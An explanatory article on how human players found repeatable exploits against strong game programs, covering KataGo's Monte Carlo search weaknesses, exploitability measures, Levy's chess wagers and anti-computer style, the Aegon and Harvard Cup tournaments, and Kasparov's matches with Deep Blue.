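# How human players have found and used exploits against game programs that normally beat them

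## What counts as an exploit, and how game programs choose their moves

In February 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program named KataGo, as Choi reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and professionals playing their normal game do not beat it on even terms. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, was given a two-stone head start in a three-game match against a later version. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at the same handicap,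 and few in the Go world expected a human to win the match.

Pelrine is a much weaker Go player than Shin, but he had learned one plan that KataGo answered badly, and he kept using it. Here, an exploit is a repeatable way for a player who isn't stronger overall to beat a particular program through a specific weakness. People have looked for exploits in chess programs since the 1970s, and later in programs for poker, Go and video games. They often began with anti-computer play, which means choosing moves because the opponent is a program, even moves that would be poor against a strong human. Whether this reveals a weakness depends a good deal on how the program chooses its moves.

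### Four ways of choosing a move

Most chess programs of the twentieth century relied on deep search with a hand-written evaluation. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on down to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula its programmers wrote, which might add points for an extra piece and subtract them for an exposed king or a weak pawn. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the program and that the program will always choose the one that is best for itself, and plays the first move with the highest resulting score.

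A short trap almost never works against this design, because the search reaches far enough to find it. A slow plan may work if its benefit comes only after the last move the program examines (the horizon effect). The formula can also lack a term for something that matters, such as a blocked position in which an extra piece has nowhere useful to go. Keeping pieces on the board helps a human exploit either weakness, since every exchange leaves fewer moves to consider and lets the program look further ahead.

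Monte Carlo tree search spreads its effort unevenly. It grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and gives more attention to the moves that look promising. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the version that KataGo uses. To decide where to look next, the program walks down the tree, and on its own turns it takes the move c with the highest score:

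score(c) = V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions already examined below that move. P(c) is the probability the program assigned to the move before any search, N is the number of positions examined from the current point, n(c) is the number of those below the move, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the program reverses this rule. Each walk adds one position, or visit, and when the program has used all its visits, it usually plays the move that received the most.

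The second term pushes the search towards neglected moves, but only in proportion to P(c). Suppose only one reply refutes a plan, and the program gives that reply a prior probability of 0.1%, against 50% for the natural reply. Before the search has visited either one, the bonus for the refutation is 500 times smaller. The program may therefore choose the plan before it has properly examined the refutation, which is why traps can work against it when they fail against the older chess programs.

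In early Monte Carlo programs, V came largely from playing random games to the end. In KataGo and its relatives, V and P both come from a neural network that learns through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. One output of the network, P, proposes moves, and another, V, estimates the chance of winning. Training pushes P towards the move that the search selected and V towards the actual winner. Over millions of games, each improves the other. A network can also play without search by taking the move it rates highest. Wang and colleagues put KataGo without search at about the level of a weak professional, and the programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2 act without a tree search of this kind.

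Self-play trains a program on the positions that arise when it plays copies of itself. Wang and colleagues point out that easily discovered exploits will tend to turn up during training, where the program learns to answer them. The exploits that remain are those a copy of the program would hardly ever try. In such a position the network's estimate can be badly wrong, and search does not reliably correct it, because search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

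Poker programs also have to deal with hidden information, since neither player sees the other's cards. A player who bets every strong hand and folds every weak one gives the cards away, so good play has to include some randomness. The programs aim for an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. They commonly approach it through counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays both sides of the game repeatedly. For every decision, it adds up how much more each alternative action would have earned, and on the next pass it favours the actions with the largest totals. The average of its strategies over all the passes moves towards equilibrium.

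For full-sized poker, the result is an approximation. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes the exact equilibrium payoff in such large games as intractable to compute. Programmers therefore simplify the game, for instance by treating similar hands as identical or allowing only a few bet sizes, and a weakness can arise wherever the simplification ignores a difference that matters. The guarantee also applies only to average results, so a perfect equilibrium player still loses many individual hands. With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds.

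### Measuring a weakness

Game theory has a number for how beatable a strategy is. In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), the exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff:

exploitability(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y)

Here u(x, y) is the average payoff of strategy x against an opponent's strategy y, and v is the value of the game, the average payoff when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of x is how much more the best possible opponent wins on average against x than it would if both sides played perfectly. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

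In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value is zero, because a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. If a player instead picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock gains 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors gains 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. No mix of the three does better than always playing paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

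An edge of that size takes many rounds to show. After 100 rounds, the paper player is ten points ahead on average but will still be level or behind about one time in eight. Always playing paper is also risky, because it has an exploitability of 1 and an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors. A frozen program, which does not learn between games, never makes that switch, so every opponent can exploit the same weakness.

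Not all papers calculate exploitability the same way. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages it over the two players' strategies. If the 40-30-30 player meets a perfect one, the pair scores (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05, half the weak strategy's own score. This is why *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) equates an exploitability of ε with a bound of 2ε on what either player could gain by switching strategies.

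Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a Go program, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, but we can find a lower bound. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem, so ordinary learning methods can search for a good reply. The amount that reply wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound, because the best possible reply wins at least as much. A person who regularly beats a frozen program establishes a lower bound in the same way, through their own play.

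### Why a rating cannot show it

A superhuman program beats the best human players in most games under normal conditions, however well or badly it plays in its worst games. The usual evidence is an Elo rating. If two players' ratings differ by a given gap, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the human level beyond about 128 visits a move, and that at 512 visits its rating is more than 600 points above the top professional's. With a gap of 600 points, the higher-rated player is expected to win about 97% of games.

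The rating scale ranks all players in a single order, so it can't represent non-transitivity, a loop of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, any ratings that put rock above scissors and scissors above paper must also put rock above paper, even though paper always beats rock. Some researchers had argued that such loops fade at high levels of skill in games like Go, but Wang and colleagues found a large one. They trained a program that won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo normally beats. No single rating fits these results, because the program would have to be about 600 points above KataGo and also below the amateurs.

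The estimate of KataGo's strength relies on the assumption that these loops violate. It comes from a chain of comparisons between programs, starting with an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, which won 20 straight games against four leading professionals. The estimate is probably sound for normal play, but no one could have used it to predict Pelrine's wins.

### Telling an exploit from other wins

A win counts as an exploit if the player can repeat it, does so more often than their general strength predicts, and relies on a weakness that someone can identify. Pelrine's record of 14 wins in 15 games easily meets the second condition. A player who could win one game in ten by ordinary play would match that record less than once in a trillion attempts.

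Lee Sedol's single win over AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, does not show that he found an exploit, though he may well have hit on a real weakness. DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (2016) reports that he won after losing the first three games of a five-game match, and he then lost the last game. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game will win at least one of five about 41% of the time, so Lee may just have had a good day.

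Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo, said in an August 2026 broadcast covered by 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that people can now beat the best Go programs, though by finding a bug rather than through real strength. Ke was using "bug" loosely, since a software bug is a mistake in the code, such as one that crashes the program or mishandles the clock. A win that comes from such a mistake reveals little about how the program judges positions. In the KataGo case, the code ran as its programmers intended, and the fault lay in what the network had learned.

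Exploits that rely on loopholes in the rules are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues also trained a program that induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go. Human players then agree which stones are hopeless and remove them, but the computer rules score the board automatically, so KataGo could lose the points for an area if a few hopeless stones were left inside it. The attack won 99.9% of games. To the objection that this was only a technicality, Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. The attack is therefore a fair exploit of KataGo under computer scoring, but weak evidence about Go as people play it. It was also easy to stop. The attacking program lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple ban on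 early passing.

A handicap win usually fails the strength test, because the head start already explains the result. Two stones gave Shin a lead of about 17 points before the first move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin also had five hours on the clock, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so the lead shrank both times. Shin did use some anti-computer tactics, choosing a long, well-studied opening to use up space on the board and then avoiding fights, but these protected an advantage that the organisers had supplied.

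### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence of human exploits comes in several forms, each with weaknesses. A staged match has named players, agreed conditions and a public record, but very few games. Wang and colleagues note that even ELF OpenGo's 20 wins out of 20 are statistically compatible with a true win rate of only 83%.

An online ladder, where players meet whoever is available and rise or fall in rank, provides far more games under looser conditions. People play while distracted, and some cheat by consulting a program. They can also play the same unchanging program repeatedly and adjust to it, so its ladder rank may reflect both its general strength and its losses to regular opponents who have already found its weaknesses.

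In a public trial, anyone can play the program for a few days or weeks. Trials are good for discovering exploits because many people search at once and share what they find. They also produce chance wins, and those are the games people talk about. If opponents have a 1% chance of winning each game, they will win about ten games in 1,000.

A test position is a situation someone sets up by hand to see how the program responds. It can isolate a weakness cleanly, but an opponent may be unable to reach that position in a real game. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to an experiment in which Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board. The altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move itself, and no opponent can make it choose one.

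The most direct evidence that an exploit exists and that a human can carry it out comes from one person deliberately playing the same plan against the same program many times. The result holds for the version and settings tested, and the next release may play differently.

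## Chess matches and wagers of the 1970s and 1980s

From 1968 to 1989, the British chess master David Levy offered money to anyone whose program could beat him in a match, and for most of that time nobody won it. Levy was usually a stronger player than the programs. He also used a slow style of play that he had developed for opponents that looked only a few moves ahead. It is hard to tell from the match records how much this style contributed to his results.

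### The doomed bishop

Programmers measure a chess program's search depth in plies, or single moves by one side. The best programs of 1974 reached about five plies, and their evaluation formulas mostly counted material. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the piece values as 1 point for a pawn, a little over 3 for a knight or bishop, about 5 for a rook and about 9 for a queen.

A material count taken in the middle of an exchange is misleading. If White's queen has just captured a protected rook, White appears to be five points ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Programmers therefore added a quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth, examining only captures, until neither side has a profitable one left.

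Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the horizon effect. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) analyzes a position in which a black pawn attacks White's bishop at the edge of the board. The bishop can retreat one square, but a second black pawn can then advance and trap it. Any human player sees at once that the bishop is lost, as Friedel (2020) remarks in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, and would look for the best way to continue without it.

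Suppose the program searches three plies. It first tries a line in which the bishop retreats, the black pawn advances, and White makes some other move. The quiescence search then finds the pawn capturing the bishop, so the program scores this line as the loss of a piece.

Next the program tries pushing a pawn in the centre, where it attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the material stays about level. Black does better to capture the pushed pawn, and White then retreats the bishop, which uses up the three plies. The quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because the pawn advance that traps it is not a capture. The program scores the line as the loss of one pawn, which is better than losing a bishop, so it pushes the pawn.

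The bishop is still trapped, so on the next move the program has to delay its loss again. It now gives up a rook for a bishop, which pushes the loss of the trapped bishop past the end of the search. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a position in which they were well ahead became hopeless.

### Searching further in forcing lines

One early remedy was to search each new best line two plies deeper, as Greenblatt's program of 1967 and the Northwestern University program did. In the bishop example, the extra plies expose the pawn advance. Berliner objected that this check only catches threats that take one move to carry out, and misses those that need two or more preparatory moves. He thought programmers seldom noticed this because their programs were too weak for such threats to matter much.

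Later programs searched more deeply wherever play was forced. Regan describes extensions after captures, checks and escapes from check, as well as "singular" extensions, which search further along a move when the value of the position depends heavily on it. According to Friedel's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (2020), some programmers in the 1980s also made their programs follow suspicious lines a few plies further. A slow plan made of quiet moves may contain nothing to trigger these rules, such as a capture, a check or a single critical move, and the program then searches the plan only to its ordinary depth.

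In a 1979 game, the program Chess 4.8 lost its queen for a rook after failing to see a quiet rook move by its opponent. *Computer chess history* (Friedel, 2017) explains that the move came just after the last one the program calculated, and that the program did not consider it because it neither captured anything nor gave check. In a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called this problem, known as the horizon effect, an unresolved defect.

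Berliner also described a habit that hurt a program even when nobody was attacking it, which was taking a small gain too early. In one position, White can exchange pawns to open a column for a rook. A program searching three plies ahead makes the exchange immediately, because its score rises when the rook takes control of the column. Black then moves a rook to the same column and cancels most of the gain. A patient player would move the rook to that column first, since Black cannot prevent the exchange later.

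The other habit was moving without a plan. Berliner expected every program of the day to bring its king to the centre in a simple endgame, because the formula gave a central king a higher score. Once the king reached the highest-scoring square, the program still had to move, so the king would step back again. The winning plan was a long king march around the side of the board, which took well over five plies. An opponent could therefore keep the position closed and hope that the program would worsen its own position.

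### Levy's wager and his style

The wager began at a party in 1968, during a workshop on artificial intelligence run by Donald Michie of Edinburgh University. Levy, the Scottish champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a casual game, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls offering to bet £500, when his salary was £895 a year. Michie immediately took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Two more computer scientists, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, joined later and Michie raised his stake, bringing the total to £1,250.

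When playing against a program, Levy checked before each move that it had no sequence of three, five or perhaps seven moves that would win material. He then made slow moves whose purpose would appear only much later. Levy said the program just played the current position. Every so often it weakened its own pawns or moved a piece away from an area he meant to enter later.

Levy was already playing somewhat like this in October 1975, when he took on twelve programs at once in Minneapolis. Newborn (1977), in *David vs. 12 Goliaths*, reports that Levy departed from the programs' stored opening moves as soon as he could and generally kept the games fairly closed. Two programs, Chess 4.4 and Treefrog, still got ahead of him, but both games ended in draws because neither program could find a plan for winning.

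David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote the program Chess at Northwestern University, and it kept improving. Version 4.6 won the 1977 world computer championship against fifteen other programs, in a field drawn from eight countries, as Sports Illustrated reported in *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977). Levy had seen no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

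### The 1978 match with Chess 4.7

The deciding match took place in Toronto in August 1978, just before the ten years ran out. Levy sat in a soundproof glass booth, and Chess 4.7 ran on a Control Data supercomputer in Minneapolis. Levy drew the first of six planned games, won the second and third, lost the fourth and won the fifth, which gave him the match by 3½ to 1½ without a sixth game. The score is the same in his own account and in the move lists in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*.

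Levy nearly lost the first game because of the style, which he later said he had overdone. By move nine he had pulled a knight back to his first row, and on move twelve the program gave up a knight to break open the pawns around his king. He held on for a draw after 64 moves.

The third game went much more as Levy intended. Playing White, he used his second move to push a pawn at the left edge one square forward, which threatened nothing. The players then exchanged a pawn and a knight each, which left Levy without a pawn on the second column from the left, so his rooks could use it. On move 12 the program pushed its own pawn on that column two squares forward to attack Levy's queen. Levy moved the queen away, and the pawn was now a target.

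Between moves 14 and 23, Levy brought both rooks to this column and exchanged queens, which removed the most dangerous pieces. The program's moves had much less direction. One of its rooks went from its corner to the fourth column, to the second on the next turn, later back to the fourth, and back to the corner on move 32.

On move 28 Levy advanced his edge pawn again and offered it for capture. When a black pawn took it, the column opened and Levy's rook moved deep into the program's position. A few exchanges later Levy had a passed pawn, meaning that no enemy pawn could stop it from reaching the far side and becoming a queen. Material was still equal. The program spent its next four moves bringing a knight towards Levy's king, which helped it win a pawn on move 38. By then Levy's passed pawn was one step from becoming a queen. He won four moves later, while the program was a pawn ahead.

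The ending resembles Berliner's account of programs that take any gain within reach. But the move list does not record what the search found, and Black may have had no good defence by then.

### How much the style added

Levy put his international rating at the time at about 2,360 to 2,370 and judged Chess 4.7 to be at least 200 points weaker. Over five games, a player with a 200-point advantage is expected to score 3.8 points (76%), and a player with a 100-point advantage 3.2. Levy scored 3.5, which his ordinary playing strength is enough to explain.

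Levy's 2005 estimate of the gap is doubtful because he had formed his view of the program partly by playing anti-computer chess against it. If that style made the program look weak, he would have underrated its general strength, and the style would account for more of his success.

Levy scored 3.5 points in the four games in which he kept to his style, while a player with a 200-point rating advantage would be expected to score 3.0. The half-point difference is small, since a player with that advantage and no special method would score at least 3.5 about 42% of the time, assuming one game in five is a draw.

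The fourth game comes closest to a comparison of sharp and slow play. Levy was leading 2½ to ½ and felt sure he could keep winning, so he decided to see what would happen if he played sharply. He chose an opening that he himself called unsound, and the program, he said, "just killed" him. He returned to slow play and won the fifth game comfortably. The player, the program and the week were the same, which is more control than most matches of this kind offer.

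This is still only one game. On the same assumptions, a player rated 200 points higher loses about one game in seven regardless of style, and is more likely than not to lose at least one of five games. Levy was also taking an acceptable risk, and he said he only became serious again afterwards.

The opening is a bigger problem. The move list shows that the players exchanged queens on move eight, with Levy a pawn behind, and that he never recovered in the remaining 47 moves. Most of the game was therefore an endgame he entered at a disadvantage. A sound opening with plenty of tactics would have tested sharp play more fairly.

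Levy played another sharp game in February 1979, on German television, against Chess 4.8. He offered a pawn in the opening and later gave up a knight and a rook for an attack. He then overlooked a check on move 17 and thought he was lost. After a break in the connection, the operator mistakenly restarted the program with a setting that rated it 200 points stronger than Levy, so it avoided a draw by repetition and lost a pawn. Levy later missed a win when both players had only fifteen minutes left, and the game ended in a draw after 89 moves.

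Levy got into trouble in both of his sharp games and in one of his four quiet ones. That fits his view that sharp play suited the program, but six games are too few to show much about the size of the effect. To measure it, he would have had to play many games against the same version of the program, choosing his style at random for each.

Evidence from other players has similar limits. Keene (1989), in *Computer slayer*, reports that Ildikó Mádl, a member of Hungary's Olympic gold-medal women's team, lost a tactical game to a chess computer sold in ordinary shops. Keene chose the game to show the danger of open fights with machines, and it was played in a speed tournament, where a human has little time to check for tricks.

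### Cray Blitz in 1984 and Deep Thought in 1989

After the first wager, Levy bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a match for another five years. In April 1984, Levy beat the world computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in a four-game match in London. He had trained with another international master, Danny Kopec, and they had developed what Levy called the "do-nothing" strategy.

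The match contained less chess than the score suggests. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4*, Cray Blitz lost the second and third games through hardware failures, although Levy remembered one forfeit at most. The team also had to relay each move by terminal and telephone between London and a computer in Minnesota, which took about a minute a move and led to errors. Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers, did not think the team would have won even without these problems. By the wiki's account, only two games were free of hardware failures, which is too few to separate the effect of the style from that of Levy's training and general strength.

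Levy then offered $1,000 of his own money to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. Deep Thought, which had already beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen, won the prize in London on December 12 and 13, 1989. Levy's interview and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* both give the score as 4–0 to the program. Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years and had predicted exactly this result.

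Chess computers had become much faster by the end of the 1980s. During the 1979 television game, Chess 4.8 took 245 seconds to examine 713,868 positions for one move, or about 2,900 a second. Michie put the top computers of 1989 at over 700,000 a second, some 240 times as many. Regan estimates that even with very efficient pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, so the additional speed allowed a search roughly three plies deeper.

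Three plies are not enough to reveal a twenty-move plan, and Levy got a very good position in the first game. He lost the game because the program calculated far more of the short-range tactics than he did. His method had always depended on surviving those tactics while his slow plan developed, and against Deep Thought he no longer could. The match was not a clean test of the do-nothing style, because in the third game Levy sacrificed a bishop on move eight to attack the program's king. He lost that game in 22 moves.

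Michie had meanwhile described an attempt to teach the style to someone else. He summarised the style in Levy's words, "do nothing — but do it very well", and said that it did not work against human masters. Levy briefed Dominic Lawson, a former county player whom Michie informally rated at about 2,250, for about an hour before Lawson played Deep Thought in a 30-minute game. According to Michie, quoted by Keene, the program played so poorly in the quiet positions that it nearly lost, but Lawson then ran short of time and lost. This suggests that a weaker player could learn to reach good positions against the program, but it was one informal game, the assessment came from an admirer of the method, and Lawson still could not turn his position into a win.

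## Chess matches and tournaments from 1986 to the end of human wins

Grandmasters kept beating chess programs for more than a decade after Levy no longer could. They calculated better than he did, and after Deep Thought showed its strength, they began studying the programs' games for weaknesses. Kasparov (2010), world champion from 1985 to 2000, recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985. He won every game, but he got into trouble in one and had to trick the machine with a sacrifice it should have declined. In 2006 his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to a program anyone could buy.

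### Ways to beat a better calculator

*Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses that players looked for in the programs of the early 1990s, beginning with closed positions. Pawns capture diagonally but move straight ahead, so two opposing pawns that meet head-on block each other. Several blocked pairs in the centre close the position, and both sides have to manoeuvre behind their pawns until one side opens it with a pawn push.

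The wall removes most short tactics because the pieces can't reach each other. The game then depends on where the pieces stand when the position opens, perhaps fifteen moves later and well beyond the program's search. Until then, the evaluation formula gave quiet moves almost the same score.

The Australian master Darryl Johansen beat Deep Thought this way in Sydney in 1991. He closed the centre with a pawn push on move seven. The program, playing Black, then had one active plan, which was to advance a pawn two squares on the king's side, but it never did so. Müller and Schaeffer criticise almost all its moves from 15 to 22. Johansen used the time to build an attack on the other side of the board and won in 37 moves. According to Wei's *Kasparov draws vs. X3D Fritz* (2003), Boris Alterman once used an extreme version of the idea against the program Deep Fritz, building a solid wall of pawns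 across the whole board.

The formulas also gave points to pieces that could no longer do anything. A bishop shut in a corner behind the opponent's pawns may never move again, but a simple formula still gives it most of its three points. In 1993 the program Hitech captured a pawn with a rook against David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951. The material looked level, but the rook was trapped, and Bronstein won ten moves later.

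Bronstein preferred complicated games to closed positions, and he usually complicated them by giving up a pawn to attack the king. Programs of the period rarely scored any positional factor as worth more than a pawn, so he could expect them to accept the sacrifice. This was riskier than playing a closed position, because an attack on the king involves the kind of tactics that programs calculate well.

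A fortress is a position that the stronger side cannot break into, however much extra material it has. The usual evaluation counts the material and gives the stronger side a winning score. Either player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but a program takes this into account only when the fiftieth move comes within its search.

Suppose a program is two points ahead and looks ten moves ahead for each side. For the first forty moves, shuffling its pieces scores +2. After that, every line in which it only shuffles ends in a draw under the fifty-move rule and scores 0. A pawn push that opens the position for the opponent might still score +1, so the program plays it. A fortress can therefore give a human a draw from a position that looks lost, and sometimes a win if the program damages its own position to avoid the draw.

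Players also chose unusual opening moves to take programs out of their opening books. An opening book is a file of stored moves, mostly from master games and published analysis, that lets a program play good moves without calculating them. An unusual move forces the program to start calculating early, in a position where the benefits of a good move may lie far beyond its search. But such moves are often rare because they are slightly bad, and the human also gives up their own opening knowledge.

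### The Aegon and Harvard Cup tournaments

The largest record of people playing chess programs comes from The Hague, where the insurance company Aegon hosted a tournament every year from 1986 to 1997. Equal numbers of humans and programs took part, and every game was between a human and a program. In each round, the organisers paired opponents with similar scores. *Computer Chess in the Early 1990s* (Chess for All Ages, 2015) quotes a description of the early human entrants as mostly local players, some of them anti-computer specialists.

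The Harvard Cup, held six times in the United States from 1989 to 1995, allowed only grandmasters on the human side. Each player had 25 minutes per game, much less than at Aegon. The scores below list the humans first.

| Year | Aegon | Human share | Harvard Cup | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 53–43 | 55% | – | – |
| 1989 | 57½–23 | 71% | 13½–2½ | 84% |
| 1990 | 47–37 | 56% | – | – |
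| 1991 | humans level or ahead | – | 12–4 | 75% |
| 1992 | humans level or ahead | – | 18–7 | 72% |
| 1993 | 93½–98½ | 49% | 27–9 | 75% |
| 1994 | 114–114 | 50% | 29½–18½ | 61% |
| 1995 | programs won clearly | – | 23½–12½ | 65% |
| 1996 | programs won clearly | – | – | – |
| 1997 | programs won narrowly | – | – | – |

The 1989 Aegon score adds up to half a point more than the 80 games allow. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1989*, a broken connection prevented one of Hitech's games, and the organisers gave Hitech's opponent a win. Hitech then drew an extra game that counted only for its side. The programs came out ahead for the first time in 1993, though only one finished in the top five, according to The Independent's *Chess*.

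These totals are a poor measure of how fast the programs improved, because the entrants changed every year. Six people are named in both the 1989 standings and those for 1993, which are listed in Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1993*. Together they scored 21½ out of 30 (72%) in 1989 and 18 out of 36 (50%) in 1993. Five of the six did worse, including Martin Voorn, who went from three points out of five to none out of six. The pairings differed between the two years, but much of the decline probably reflects stronger programs.

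It is harder to tell whether specialists did better than higher-rated players, because the standings don't list ratings or identify specialists. In 1989 the only grandmaster, Hans Ree, scored 4½ out of 5, while two players without that title, Ad van den Berg and Fred van der Vliet, won all their games. In 1990 the Dutch national master Blokhuis scored 5 out of 6, as many as the grandmaster Jeroen Piket and one more than Bronstein. These results roughly fit the idea that practice against programs could make up for a lower rating, but each player played too few games to establish it.

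The specialists' advantage may also have depended on which program they played. Berliner (1990), in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, describes the humans as "well versed in playing computers" and used to beating the best commercial machines. Hitech, Berliner's own program, scored 5 out of 6 and beat both of the previous year's joint winners. The next best program scored 3. In the games without Hitech, the humans scored 46 of 78 points, or 59%.

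Bronstein's results are the best evidence that someone learned how to do this. He lost badly to Hitech in 1990, then scored 11½ out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 tournaments combined, aged 68 and 69. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated about 545 points above the opposition. Bronstein was rated 2,405 in 1993, so his rating alone would explain the result only if the programs had averaged about 1,860. They were surely stronger than that. At the 1992 Harvard Cup, the program Socrates beat three of its five grandmaster opponents, though in fast games, which suit programs. Bronstein's best two years out of eight were 1992 and 1993, but he scored at least 4 out of 6 in all eight.

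Joel Benjamin stood out in the same way at the Harvard Cup. In 1993 he won all six of his games, while the other grandmasters scored 70%. In 1994 he scored 6½ out of 8, or 81%, while the others scored 57.5%. Before the 1995 event, he had won 14 games there, drawn five and lost none.

Programmers argued about what Aegon could show. In April 1996 Uski (1996) complained in *AEGON IS UNFAIR!* that some programmers had entered two or three versions of a program and could later advertise whichever did best. Robert Hyatt, of the Cray Blitz team, replied that nobody could draw scientific conclusions from the totals while the human and computer line-ups kept changing. Vincent Diepeveen, who had entered his own program, thought the first 20 or 30 moves showed the programs' faults better than the results did. He said every program lost positions with a closed centre and no open columns unless the human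 gave away a piece, and that the humans, many of whom were elderly or journalists, often did.

Another participant in the discussion thought that the published rating lists overstated the programs' strength by about 200 points, and Hyatt agreed. The Swedish association SSDF, for example, compiled its list by having programs play one another. An error of 200 points would mean that a program expected to score 76% against a human actually scored 50%. Anti-computer play could produce this error, because programs didn't use it against each other. A list that started at the wrong level could also produce it, since games between programs don't measure where they stand on the human scale.

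### How much odd openings helped

The best-documented attempts to avoid the programs' stored opening moves went badly. Bronstein was probably trying this in his 1990 loss to Hitech, when he moved his queen six times in nine moves. The program won in 24 moves. At the 1994 Harvard Cup, the grandmaster Alexander Shabalov chose an old and rarely played opening on his second move against WChess. The program gave up a pawn for active pieces, a method usually used by the human player, and won in 40 moves.

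Diepeveen said that humans usually got programs out of their opening books within a few moves, after which even fast programs had positional trouble against players rated 1,900. But his own program left its book after four moves against the grandmaster Rafael Vaganian, once among the world's top ten, and still reached a good endgame. He attributed the difference to the type of position, saying that programs played well with open files and badly in a closed centre, whether or not they were still in the book.

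Some wins with odd openings fit this explanation. Johansen opened against Deep Thought with a one-square pawn push that few masters play, but he won because the program had no plan in the closed position that followed. At Aegon in 1995, the Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel played the program Hiarcs and moved a bishop out on his third move and back to its starting square on his fifth. That game also became closed, and he won in 35 moves. Odd openings seem to have helped when they led to a blocked position, and to have done little good or some harm when they left the game open.

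Players often exchanged pieces early and waited for the program to go wrong in the endgame, but this was no more reliable. Zsuzsa Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, tried this against MChess Pro in 1995 and lost the endgame. Benjamin chose a solid opening with an early queen exchange against WChess in the 1994 playoff and only drew.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997

IBM hired the Deep Thought team in 1989 and paid for a much faster machine, Deep Blue. In 1993 an early version lost a four-game match to the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen by 2½ to 1½. In the first game Larsen exchanged all the program's knights, leaving it with two bishops and few open lines for them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, said this shouldn't have worked if the team had simply told the program to exchange some pawns to give the bishops more room. Many of the weaknesses that humans found were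 like this one, and programmers could often correct them once they knew about them.

Kasparov played a six-game match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the first game, studied the program's play for weaknesses, then won three of the next five games and drew the other two, for a score of 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most observers thought he was getting stronger as the match went on.

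In August 1996 IBM hired Benjamin, the most successful human player at the Harvard Cup, to work full time on the program's chess knowledge and help remove the weaknesses he had exploited. The new Deep Blue was also twice as fast, examining about 200 million positions a second.

For the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov planned to avoid early fights, play slowly, and wait for the program to make positional mistakes while making no tactical mistakes himself. The plan worked in the first game. He opened quietly, gave up a rook for a pawn and a bishop or knight, and won the endgame. None of his pieces went beyond the fourth row, halfway up the board.

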